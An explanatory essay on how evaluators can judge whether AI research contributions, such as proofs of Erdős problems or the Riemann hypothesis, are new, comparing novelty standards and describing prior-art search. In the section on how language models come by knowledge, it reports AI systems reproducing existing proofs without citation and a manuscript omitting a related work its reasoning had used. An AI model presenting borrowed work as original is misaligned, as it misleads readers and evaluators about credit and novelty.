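# Judging whether an AI system's research contribution is new

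## What evaluators are asked to decide

An AI system's research contribution is a finding, such as a proof, a software flaw or a proposed mechanism for a disease, that a machine produced alone or with people. Judging its novelty means deciding how far it goes beyond what people already knew. This problem already existed in the 1980s, when a program called BACON fitted equations to numerical data and arrived at well-known scientific laws. BACON was interesting as a model of how discovery works, but it added nothing to physics. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to run its own experiments on yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself.

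In 2026 AI research results became far more numerous and far harder to classify. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of mathematical problems, many of them famous. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, found with the company's language model Claude. Evaluators have to decide what kind of advance each of these is, and the word "new" is not specific enough to describe it.

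### A scale of novelty

A *new instance* is a previously unreported finding that fits a class, method or concept the field already has. For example, a gardener who breeds a rose in a colour no catalogue lists has produced a new instance, because the flower is still a rose.

A *transfer* applies an established method to a problem or field where nobody had used it. For example, hospitals brought the pilot's pre-flight checklist into the operating theatre.

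A *new category* is a finding that the field's existing classes, methods or concepts cannot adequately describe, so the field has to add a new one. Similarly, a recycling centre with bins for paper, glass and metal needs another bin when someone first brings in a phone battery.

King argues that new categories are hard for a machine because a system that can only vary the numbers in a formula will find only hypotheses that those numbers can express. To go further, it has to invent new entities or relations. Language models can easily coin new terms, but on King's account an invented concept is justified only when it compresses observations, supports correct predictions and survives experiments.

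The three kinds overlap. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 families in OpenAI's release and graded the central idea of each as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. Some of the grades fell between these categories, such as "combination bordering new" and "new use; leaning new". The second describes a proof about Thompson's group F, an infinite group. The proof applies a 1983 theorem about maps that move every point by at least some fixed distance to a long-open question in group theory. This is a transfer, but part of the argument around the borrowed theorem is original to the manuscript.

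Xie's top grade covers any proof design without a known precedent, including one built from classical parts, so it is a lower bar than a new category as defined here. The survey found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians think about parts of geometry and number theory. Its grades are provisional. An AI system did the initial reading, some entries had no fresh literature search, and Xie chose the families because they were famous.

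Parts of a single proof can also fall at different points on the scale. In the entry on the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, Xie records one new identity and calls the rest a combination. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues for grading each claim separately because even papers that experts consider highly novel are rarely novel in every contribution, and people who rate whole proposals often disagree about what they are rating.

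### Five questions that arrive as one

People who ask whether an AI result is new often have several things in mind at once. There are five questions to pull apart:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Is it new to the world, or does the prior art (everything public before the claimed discovery that bears on its novelty) already contain it?
3. Is it new to the system, or did the answer, or a decisive hint, reach the model from outside?
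4. Is it important to its field?
5. Who or what produced it, and how much of the decisive intellectual work did the AI do without people?

The problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind show how a correct solution can be mistaken for a new one. Scientific American reported that over several months AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column. Most of that help was literature search, in which the models found solutions that already existed. In many other cases they combined known theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two, a model built an original proof with little human input. A headline about 100 solved problems would therefore mislead readers who took most of the solutions to be new, even though the solutions are correct.

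The opposite mismatch appears in a thought experiment in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), where a system starts with only the foundations of mathematics and has to rebuild the rest. Its early theorems would all be new to the system but already known to everyone else. If a researcher pastes the key step from an unpublished notebook into a prompt and the model completes the proof, the theorem is new to the world, but the idea behind it came from the researcher.

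The importance of a result and the autonomy of the system that produced it can also vary independently. King proposes six levels of autonomy and insists on reporting them separately from significance, because a system running experiments within limits set by people may make an important discovery while a fully independent one produces trivial results. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) similarly separates whether an output deserves scientific trust from whether the process behind it should be called autonomous. For mathematics, Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes applying the same standard of correctness with or without AI and giving people credit only for what the tools could not have supplied, such as choosing the problem or finding the decisive reformulation.

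### How a language model comes by its knowledge

The third question barely arises for a human author, but it does for a language model because of how the model learns. A developer trains it to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers over an enormous body of writing. What it learns is stored in those numbers, with no record of which document contributed what.

The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. A result published before the cutoff may be in the training data, and one published afterwards should not be. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of research agents on recent biomedical papers, lists developers' cutoff dates of June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the cutoff is not always clear, because developers usually train in stages. The main training text for Nemotron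 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026 (*Beyond Passing Tests*, 2026). The two papers also disagree on which developers publish a cutoff. *BioStudyBench* lists dates for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai, while *Beyond Passing Tests* found none. Models can also be wrong about their own cutoffs. In a comparison by *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gave.

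A system can also gain information after training. Many systems can search the web or a document collection, and the retrieved passages are added to the model's input. Prompts also supply information, including the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites a version of Anthropic's Claude app with a stated cutoff of November 2024, whose instructions reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025. An evaluator can't simply tell a model to disregard what it learned after a certain date; *BioStudyBench* rejects this approach because models still use the later knowledge.

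A referee can usually guess what a human specialist in one subfield has read, and can ask, but a model may have absorbed much of the published record in every field and can reproduce an argument without naming the source. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes the judges' findings from the second round of First Proof, which gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept unpublished. The systems did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases they translated an existing proof without citing it, keeping its terminology and notation line by line. Xie found a milder case in OpenAI's release, where a summary of the model's reasoning mentions a related earlier work six times but the finished manuscript never mentions it.

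The same breadth of reading also produces real discoveries. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in that theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to look. Wide reading therefore helps a model apply ideas from one field to another, but it also makes the model good at passing off old work as new, and evaluators may not be able to tell from the text of a proof which it has done.

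### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematics has an unusually strong way to check correctness. Lean is a programming language and checker that verifies proofs by computer. An author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. The kernel checks only the first, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

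Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, went through this process in public. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof used the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics. The code compiled for dozens of people. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another full check, of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

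All four grounds concern correctness. The theorem is also new in the sense that nobody had proved it before. It remains open whether the proof contains a new idea, and where that idea would fall between transfer and new category. Pagel (2026) pointed out on 30 November, in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, that no human has read the 17 million lines, and that by Alpöge's estimate a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. Pagel is almost certain that the proof contains new connections or techniques, but nobody yet knows where. Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument had reached 265 pages by its second version and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

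For a less famous theorem, a Lean check does not even show that the result is new. Porto warns that a theorem can compile without errors and still be an old result. Its absence from Mathlib is weak evidence of novelty, because Mathlib lacks many theorems that mathematicians published long ago but never formalised, as well as countless trivial statements that an automatic routine can prove in seconds and nobody bothered to record.

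### Who needs the verdict

Journals need to judge whether a result is new to decide what to print and whom to credit. Their editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work, so a human author must be responsible for any claim that a result is original.

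Laboratories need to judge novelty when they word an announcement. Many automated research systems also check it earlier, to decide which of their own ideas deserve computing time and human attention. If the check is bad, the system discards a good idea or spends those resources on a copy. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object fiercely to publishing first and leaving the sorting to others. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution and argue that posting a result differs from submitting it to the community that vets and absorbs mathematics. This complaint has little force against the correctness of a Lean-checked theorem but more on novelty, because comparing an argument with earlier ones takes a reader, and readers are scarce.

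A security team first needs to know whether anyone has already reported the flaw, since a known flaw may already have a fix. If the flaw is a new instance of a known class, such as a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory, the team has to patch it and perhaps search nearby code for similar mistakes. A new class of flaw takes much more work because existing scanners do not detect it. The team has to build a way to detect it and then recheck software it had passed as safe.

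Forecasters need the verdict to answer the hardest question, which is whether AI can open new lines of research or only exhaust the existing ones. In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), described models as very good at searching long lists of problems for low-hanging fruit. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* took a similar view in August, adding that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework and that this limit might not last. The autumn's result on the Riemann hypothesis showed that AI is not limited to easy problems. Whether an AI has now developed a new framework is harder to judge while the year's largest proof remains unread.

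Direct evidence on whether machines can pick their own questions is thin. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own topics and produced five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low, but nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. For a forecast, it matters a good deal whether a contribution is a new instance, a transfer or a new category. New instances and transfers draw on the stock of problems and methods that people already have, while a new category adds to it. A count of solved problems mostly measures how much of the existing stock has been used.

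### The order of the work

An evaluator first states the claim narrowly, splits it into parts where necessary, and decides what would count as new. The next step is to check that the result is correct, since the novelty of a false result isn't worth grading. The evaluator then searches for earlier work. One matching publication refutes a claim to be first, but finding none is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. King lists inaccessible papers, bad indexing and unexpected terminology among the reasons a search can miss existing work. Next, the evaluator checks whether the answer could have reached the model through its training data, search tools or prompts, and then separates the model's contribution from that of the people involved. It makes sense to place the result on the scale from new instance to new category only after these steps. That placement requires specialists, because mathematicians,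 security engineers and biologists draw the boundaries of existing categories differently. The evaluator can judge importance later, and often must wait until other researchers have tried to use the result.

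## Proposed criteria for novelty

Philosophers, patent offices, mathematicians and AI laboratories have all written criteria for what counts as new, and their criteria differ. The differences are easiest to see in a case where opinions about AI don't affect the judgment. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, provided such a case in 1986.

Raynaud's syndrome is a condition in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. Doctors studying it had reported that some patients have unusually viscous blood, and diet researchers had reported that fish oil lowers blood viscosity. Swanson read both sets of papers and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. King writes that no publication had connected the two directly, and that the case showed new hypotheses can go unnoticed in the literature because nobody can read all of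 it. Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed symptoms in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease.

Every fact Swanson used was already in print, so whether the hypothesis was new depends on the standard.

### New to a mind, new to history

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in an essay on her work in The Marginalian (2026), distinguished two meanings of "new". An idea is personally creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if a thousand people had it earlier. It is historically creative if nobody had it before. Any idea that is new to history is also new to whoever has it. Champion uses this point in *Strong Novelty Regained* to argue that researchers should care about what a system learns as well as what the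 world learns from it.

A result that is new to an AI system is evidence of the system's ability, while one that is new to the world is evidence of a contribution. Boden's definition of creativity requires an idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new, so an evaluator who applies it in full is also judging importance and the audience's reaction.

Boden's better-known scheme, set out in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), divides creativity into three forms by how new ideas arise, and Boden holds that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a composer sets a folk tune to a dance beat. Exploratory creativity finds something that an accepted set of rules allows but nobody had tried, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not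 have had before, as when Arnold Schoenberg gave up the home key.

Roughly, exploration produces new instances, many transfers are combinations, and transformation produces new categories. Swanson's hypothesis is a combination. It is also a transfer, because it applies a known remedy for viscous blood to a disease for which nobody had tried it.

The scheme works well when the rules are written down, as in chess. Research has no such written rules, so evaluators can disagree about whether a finding changed the rules or merely used a neglected one. *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) offers a finer division. Something new to a mind can fit into the existing system, as a new word fits into a language. It can shift the whole system, like a change of grammar. It can also form a loosely connected subsystem, like a technical jargon, or stand outside the system, like a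 foreign language. Even quantum mechanics may not be a change of grammar, tsvibt suggests, because most people who learn it keep their everyday intuitions and their Newtonian mechanics, and use each where it works. If quantum mechanics is debatable, evaluators should expect arguments over whether a machine's proof has transformed number theory.

### Patent law's two steps

Patent examiners decide what is new in two steps. First, they look for a single earlier document that discloses every element of the claim. Two documents that disclose all the elements only when combined are not enough. Suppose an inventor claims an umbrella with a torch in the handle and a whistle on the strap. If one old catalogue shows the torch and another shows the whistle, the claim passes this first step.

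It will probably fail the second step, where the examiner asks whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The examiner may now combine documents if that person would have had a reason to. American lawyers call this requirement non-obviousness, and European lawyers call it inventive step. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious when it only yields predictable results. American courts also look at outside evidence, such as whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem.

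This standard is the most practical because it separates whether the record already contains the claim from whether reaching it took any invention. Examiners also apply it to a precisely worded claim, so the claimant has to say what is supposed to be new.

The weak point of patent law's obviousness test is the skilled person, a legal fiction who knows all the relevant prior art but has only ordinary inventiveness. No human specialist has ever fitted that description, and a language model comes closer to it than anyone. An evaluator who borrows the test has to decide whether the skilled person can use a language model. If so, more results become obvious with each model release, and an inventive result may become obvious within months. Hindsight is a second problem, since almost any connection looks inevitable once someone has made it. And because abstract ideas and laws of nature cannot be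 patented, evaluators have no body of patent decisions on theorems to consult.

Swanson's hypothesis easily passes the first step, but whether it passes the second is debatable. A skilled person looking for ways to reduce blood viscosity would have found the fish-oil papers, and from there the inference is short. However, the result was not predictable. Only some patients had viscous blood, and the later trial found no benefit in one of its two groups.

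### Strong novelty and the argument from presuppositions

Some philosophers hold that machine learning can't produce the deepest kind of novelty, because people build their existing concepts into the machine. Champion reconstructs the argument from work by Emanuele Ratti on biology and Florian Boge on deep learning. It has two premises:

1. Strong novelty is a change in the concepts that scientists use to describe phenomena.
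2. A model that people design with existing concepts does not bring about significant change in those concepts.

A designer who builds existing concepts into a model may limit how new its results can be. Ratti grades novelty in molecular biology on three levels, from lowest to highest: adding a model to an existing family, revising the family, and changing the background concepts. Ratti concludes that machine learning reaches only the lowest level in practice, because biologists label the training examples with concepts they already have and use existing theory to decide which unexpected outputs to trust. Boge allows that a neural network might prompt a radical shift, but only if someone with the right exotic ideas interprets its results.

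Champion rejects both premises. The main example against the second is a neural network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would strike. Its designers used ordinary labels, marking each location as hit or not hit. Seismologists already understood what an aftershock is but lacked a good theory of how aftershocks relate to the main shock, and the labels did not specify that relation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the existing theoretical model. Researchers then studied the network's predictions and found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in them.

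Champion disputes the first premise, arguing that conceptual change is only one of five kinds of strong novelty. The aftershock network is an example of *blindness reduction*, which reduces scientists' uncertainty about whether an idea is worth pursuing. *Surprise* reverses a belief scientists already held. A program that searches for quantum-optics experiments found a way to entangle photons in ten dimensions with two crystals. Physicists had thought that two such crystals could give at most nine (three times three). *Elimination of deep ignorance* makes people aware of a true claim that nobody had considered. In one study, a model trained on arrest records and defendants' photographs led economists to notice that judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced.

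The remaining two kinds are *conceptual change* itself and *learning from data independently of local theory*. Local theory is the theory that defines or explains the thing being studied. Astronomers learned from data independently of local theory when they had an algorithm sort galaxies into ten new classes using 49 observed attributes, without deciding in advance what should separate the classes.

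The reply shows that the second premise fails as a general rule, but the aftershock case isn't the missing example of conceptual change, because it gave seismologists a better choice of quantities rather than a new concept. The quantum-optics case is closer. The physicists drew a general principle from the machine's design, named it, and applied it to other experiments, though it was still people who formed the concept. Champion also defines strong novelty by its impact on knowledge or on the direction of research, which makes importance part of the criterion again. A reader can accept all these cases as strong science and still say that none of them added a new category.

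These cases also involve programs built for one problem each. A language model inherits far more human concepts than an aftershock predictor does, which ought to strengthen Ratti's worry. But a language model can also propose a definition in words, which a classifier with fixed labels cannot do.

On Champion's account, Swanson eliminated deep ignorance, because specialists had never considered whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's and so neither believed nor doubted it. But the definition applies only to true claims, so nobody in 1986 could have said with confidence that Swanson had met it.

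### Discovery as crossing a gap

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman ask instead what someone has to do to count as a discoverer. On their account, a discoverer either reveals a gap in knowledge, by finding something that existing theory cannot accommodate, or bridges a known gap with a solution. Jocelyn Bell Burnell revealed a gap in 1967 when she noticed a regular signal in a radio telescope's output, which turned out to come from the first known pulsar. The palaeontologists who searched the Canadian Arctic for a fossil between fish and land animals bridged a gap when they found *Tiktaalik*. The farmers who hit the Terracotta Army while digging a well did neither, because they exposed it by accident and archaeologists worked out what it meant.

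Duede and Friedman argue against the view that a discoverer needs certain mental capacities that AI systems supposedly lack, such as competence in the field, insight into the limits of that competence, or broad knowledge of the subject. They reply that Bell Burnell lacked these capacities too, yet no reasonable person denies that she discovered the pulsar. She was a second-year doctoral student who could not explain the signal and called it "scruff".

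Duede and Friedman's example of a machine discoverer is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that worked on bin packing, the task of placing items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible when the items arrive one at a time. Programmers had long relied on two simple rules, which put each item either in the first box with room or in the box it fills most tightly. FunSearch had a language model write new rules as code, tested each one, fed the best back to the model and repeated this about a million times. The final rule packs tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the discovery to the system because its human designers could not have reached the rule alone.

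Duede and Friedman's strongest opponents say, without mentioning mental capacities, that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, as someone who can present a finding and answer for it. Duede and Friedman concede that current AI systems mostly lack this standing, but they regard it as a social convention that could change. They don't claim that an AI system is a scientist or should win prizes.

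The case against mental requirements is convincing, but the line between a discoverer and a tool is less so. Duede and Friedman exclude pocket calculators because these only speed up solutions that people could in principle reach. But people could in principle also write a million packing rules and test each one. The difference looks like one of degree, and the account gives no way to measure it. It also sets no minimum size for a gap, and they say the minimum will depend on the interests of whoever is classifying the episode. Swanson probably qualifies, because he bridged the gap between a known disease and an unknown treatment.

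### Measuring the shortest proof

In mathematics, one can try to measure how far a result lies from existing knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* includes such a test among its ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself. Under this test, a theorem is new if every proof of it from the machine's existing knowledge is long.

The definition takes a few steps. Write l(s) for the length of a statement s. The complexity of a proof is the total length of all the statements in it. The complexity of a theorem P is that of its least complex proof:

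m(P) = the minimum, over all proofs p of P, of Σ l(s), summing over the statements s in p

A related quantity, the efficiency E(P) = m(P) / l(P), is meant to capture importance. It is high when a short statement requires a long proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and took Andrew Wiles more than a hundred pages to prove.

No program can calculate m(P) over all possible proofs. Limiting the depth of the search makes it computable, but the number of statements to search grows very quickly with depth. A known proof gives only an upper bound on m(P). The 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis do not rule out a proof that fits in a notebook. Finding a short proof can therefore show that a theorem is not new, but in practice the measure can rarely be used to show that a theorem is new. The measure also depends on the formal system, since a theorem can be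 easy to reach from one set of rules and hard to reach from another.

A more serious flaw is that a short proof can be very hard to find. In 2019 Hao Huang needed only a few pages to settle the sensitivity conjecture, a computer science question that had stayed open for about thirty years despite specialists' efforts. Judged by proof length, the theorem would hardly count as new. It is just as easy to find a result that proof length overrates. Nobody would call a statement of the trillionth digit of pi a discovery, but it would score well on both length and efficiency, because the statement is short and, as far as anyone knows, every proof of it is enormous.

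Swanson's hypothesis is not a theorem, but by analogy it does badly. From the published facts it takes a single step.

### Scales that include importance

Google DeepMind's researchers needed a way to report the results of Aletheia, their mathematical research agent, without exaggerating them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed five levels of mathematical significance, alongside a separate scale for how much the AI did by itself:

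- Level 0, negligible novelty: suitable for a contest or a doctoral student's exercise.
- Level 1, minor novelty: a new result that falls short of a research paper.
- Level 2, publication grade: good enough for a reputable research journal.
- Level 3, major advance: good enough for one of the top five general mathematics journals.
- Level 4, landmark breakthrough: of importance to a whole generation.

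The bottom of the scale is its most useful part. Aletheia solved or partly solved four Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Feng and colleagues rated three of the results level 0 and the fourth level 1. The problems had stood for decades, but most of the solutions were elementary. An AI system can therefore be the first to solve an open problem with a result that experts consider negligible.

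Level 2 is deliberately very broad. It covers most papers that professional mathematicians write, and Feng and colleagues warn the public not to interpret it as parity with human mathematicians. They also insist that only experts in the relevant subfield can assign a level. A more basic problem is that only levels 0 and 1 describe novelty. The higher levels describe where a paper could appear and how much it would matter. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. By the end of November, Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, clearly a level 4 result, and mathematicians still could not say whether the proof contained a new idea.

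King avoids blending the two by refusing to give a single grade. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to build, by 2050, AI systems that can make discoveries of Nobel quality. To judge whether one has done so, King sets out nine dimensions, each with its own evidence:

| Dimension | Strong evidence |
|---|---|
| Correctness | An independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Novelty | A comprehensive search for earlier work, and a record kept from before the result |
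| Autonomy | A complete log of human interventions and of where each part came from |
| Generality | Success in new fields, on new instruments and at new tasks |
| Efficiency | A start-to-finish comparison with people and with other algorithms |
| Reproducibility | Replication at other sites and by other methods |
| Explanation | A controlled study of whether the system improves people's understanding |
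| Safety | Adversarial tests, an audit and a record of incidents |
| Significance | The views of independent experts, and what later researchers do with the result |

King adds that the system must produce the decisive idea rather than retrieve it, and must succeed on more than one problem. This is the most complete of the standards and the slowest to apply. Generality, efficiency and safety are properties of a system, so a reviewer cannot judge them from a single theorem. King sets no pass mark for any row, so it is unclear what to conclude about a system that does well on six rows and badly on three.

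*AutoResearch AI* uses a shorter list of criteria: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance. It separates all five from the instruments that measure them. An expert's rating or a benchmark score is evidence that a result is new, but it can be wrong. For work that people and machines do together, *AutoResearch AI* suggests claiming only that the AI widened the range of ideas the scientist could search, because this more modest claim is easier to defend.

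### Does recombination count?

Most of these standards divide over whether joining known ideas can be genuinely new, or whether only a new conceptual framework deserves the word.

The first argument for requiring a framework is that combinations are easy to produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* gives a deliberately silly example. Suppose we start with ten true statements, join every pair with "and", and then do the same to the results. After five rounds we have about 10³² statements. Nearly all are true and unprecedented, and all of them are worthless. A standard that accepts any new combination would have to accept these. Feng and colleagues raise a related doubt about AI's successes up to early 2026. These seemed to them to come from clever manipulation or vast retrieval rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity, though they admit that this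 idea is subjective.

On the other side, King points out that many discoveries join existing facts in a way nobody had recognised. King's test is whether the system made a non-trivial contribution that changed what people could predict, explain or do. The ten-dimensional photon experiment passes, although it relies on a technique that physicists had used elsewhere since 1991. Champion adds that the line between combinations and concepts is unclear, because on one influential account people form new concepts partly by combining old ones. Large shifts may also come from small additions. tsvibt guesses that AI systems are more likely to arrive at system-wide novelty by building up pieces that fit the existing system than by reading about it.

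The defenders of recombination have the better argument about the word "genuine". If only new frameworks counted, almost nothing scientists publish would be new, and Swanson's hypothesis would rank no higher than a random pairing of a food with a disease. The "and" example shows that combinations need a filter, such as patent law's test of obviousness. But a combination that passes the filter is still a transfer or a new instance. Claiming that a machine has opened a new line of thought requires evidence of a new category, which even a long list of good combinations does not provide.

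### The verdicts on Swanson

The table puts the standards side by side. The entries for proof length and for DeepMind's levels are analogies, since both apply to mathematics.

| Standard | Was the fish-oil hypothesis new? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Boden: new to history | Yes | No earlier publication drew the link |
| Boden: form of creativity | Yes, as a combination | Both ideas were familiar, but the pairing was not |
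| Patent law: single document | Yes | No one document disclosed the whole claim |
| Patent law: obviousness | Disputed | The inference was short, but the outcome was unpredictable |
| Conceptual change only | No | Doctors described the disease as they had before |
| Champion: strong novelty | Yes, if the claim is true | Specialists had never considered it |
| Duede and Friedman: gaps | Probably | It linked a known disease to an untried treatment |
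| Proof length | No | It lay one step from published facts |
| Feng and colleagues: levels | Level 2 | A research journal published it |
| King: novelty row | Yes | The two literatures had no direct connection |

The negative verdicts come from standards that measure how far a result is from existing knowledge, while the positive ones mostly come from asking whether anyone had found the result before. Swanson's hypothesis was very close to what people knew, but nobody had proposed it. Many of the AI solutions to Erdős's problems are also close to existing knowledge but had not been found before, so one commentator can call them new and another trivial without either making a factual mistake.

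The verdict also depends on which claim is judged. Swanson proposed a treatment, and the same work showed that researchers could generate hypotheses by looking for pairs of literatures that share a middle term but never cite each other. That method became its own field, literature-based discovery. The paper offered a transfer for medicine and a plausible new category for information science.

### Choosing a standard for the purpose

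Patent law's two steps suit a journal editor best, with a stated date and a stated assumption about which AI tools the skilled person has. A security team that wants to know whether a flaw is already on record needs only the first step. A laboratory testing what its model can do should ask whether the answer was new to the model. It can use problems that people have already solved, as long as the model has not seen the solutions.

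A program that generates thousands of theorems needs a filter that takes little compute, and a proof-length test with a fixed search limit will remove much of the trivia. The test should not be decisive, because it would also remove a theorem whose short proof took thirty years to find. DeepMind's levels, particularly the two lowest, are a good way to restrain claims in press releases, as long as the company also states the level of autonomy alongside them and lets outside specialists assign both.

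Champion's types suit people planning research, because they show what a project could deliver short of a new theory. Duede and Friedman's account is useful for deciding whether to call a machine a discoverer, which matters for credit, but it gives an editor little help in deciding whether to publish. Anyone who claims that a machine has matched a great scientist should have to fill in all nine rows of King's table. A forecaster asking whether AI will open new fields should use conceptual change, the strictest standard, and accept that the judgment may take years.

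Evaluators should write down their standard for novelty, whichever one they pick, before reading the result. If they choose the standard afterwards, they can judge the same result to be new or not new, as Swanson's case shows.

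## Searching for earlier work

An evaluator has to search the prior art to find out whether anyone reached a result first. A list of open problems can't replace this search, because a problem on even a respected list may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive publicly relied on such a list to claim that results were new, and the claim soon proved false.

### What "open" meant in October 2025

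The mathematician Thomas Bloom started an online database of Erdős's problems in 2023. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing it one evening when problem 339 struck him as too easy to be unsolved. He used to check such suspicions by searching Google until he found a solution. This time, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to one. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

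The first posts about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems were accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised the model's literature search and put the word "solved" in quotation marks. Sellke followed with ten problems that were "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The label "open" meant only that Bloom himself did not know of a paper containing a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

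Finding ten forgotten solutions was useful, but describing problems "listed as open" as "previously unsolved" was an error. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gave the label "open" a slightly stronger meaning, that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and found none.

Such lists were out of date long before language models could read them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them because of proofs that were already years old. More recent lists also include solved problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used AI agents to audit the status of its entries, but still had to remove a group theory problem on re-review because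 the literature already contained the answer.

Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 more or less by itself in January 2026, Tao noted that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. He also warns that people publicise successes and rarely report failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database of AI attempts on these problems, of which only one or two per cent succeeded.

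The wiki records whether people knew of related literature before the AI's attempt or found it afterwards. *From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey, extracted the wiki's counts. At least 77 entries were literature searches. In at least 37 more, the AI built on already known work, and in at least 24, people found comparable work only after the AI produced its solution. An evaluator who stopped searching on the day of the announcement would have got those 24 wrong, or at least overrated them.

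### The search, step by step

The evaluator first splits the contribution into separate claims, because it often contains both old and new ones. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had to do this with problem 935, which contains three questions. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had answered only the second. A theorem and its proof are also separate claims, since a model can find a new proof of an old theorem.

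Each claim must also answer the question people meant to ask. Bloom's site had copied problem 75 correctly from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. A 1982 paper he co-wrote stated it correctly. Anyone who searched for the 1995 wording would have compared the machine's answer with the wrong literature.

The next step is to restate each claim in the vocabulary of other fields. Problem 1089 shows why. Erdős asked for g_d(n), the smallest number of points in *d*-dimensional space that must have at least *n* different distances between them, however they are placed. In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot, so g_2(2) = 4.

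Other mathematicians had studied the same question from the opposite direction. They asked for the largest set of points that has at most *s* different distances, and they called it an *s-distance set*. If M_d(s) is the size of the largest such set, the two questions are linked by

g_d(n) = M_d(n − 1) + 1.

A search for Erdős's name and "distinct distances" could easily miss the papers on s-distance sets. In one of them, published in 1981, Bannai and Bannai settled Erdős's problem in a remark, apparently without knowing that he had posed it.

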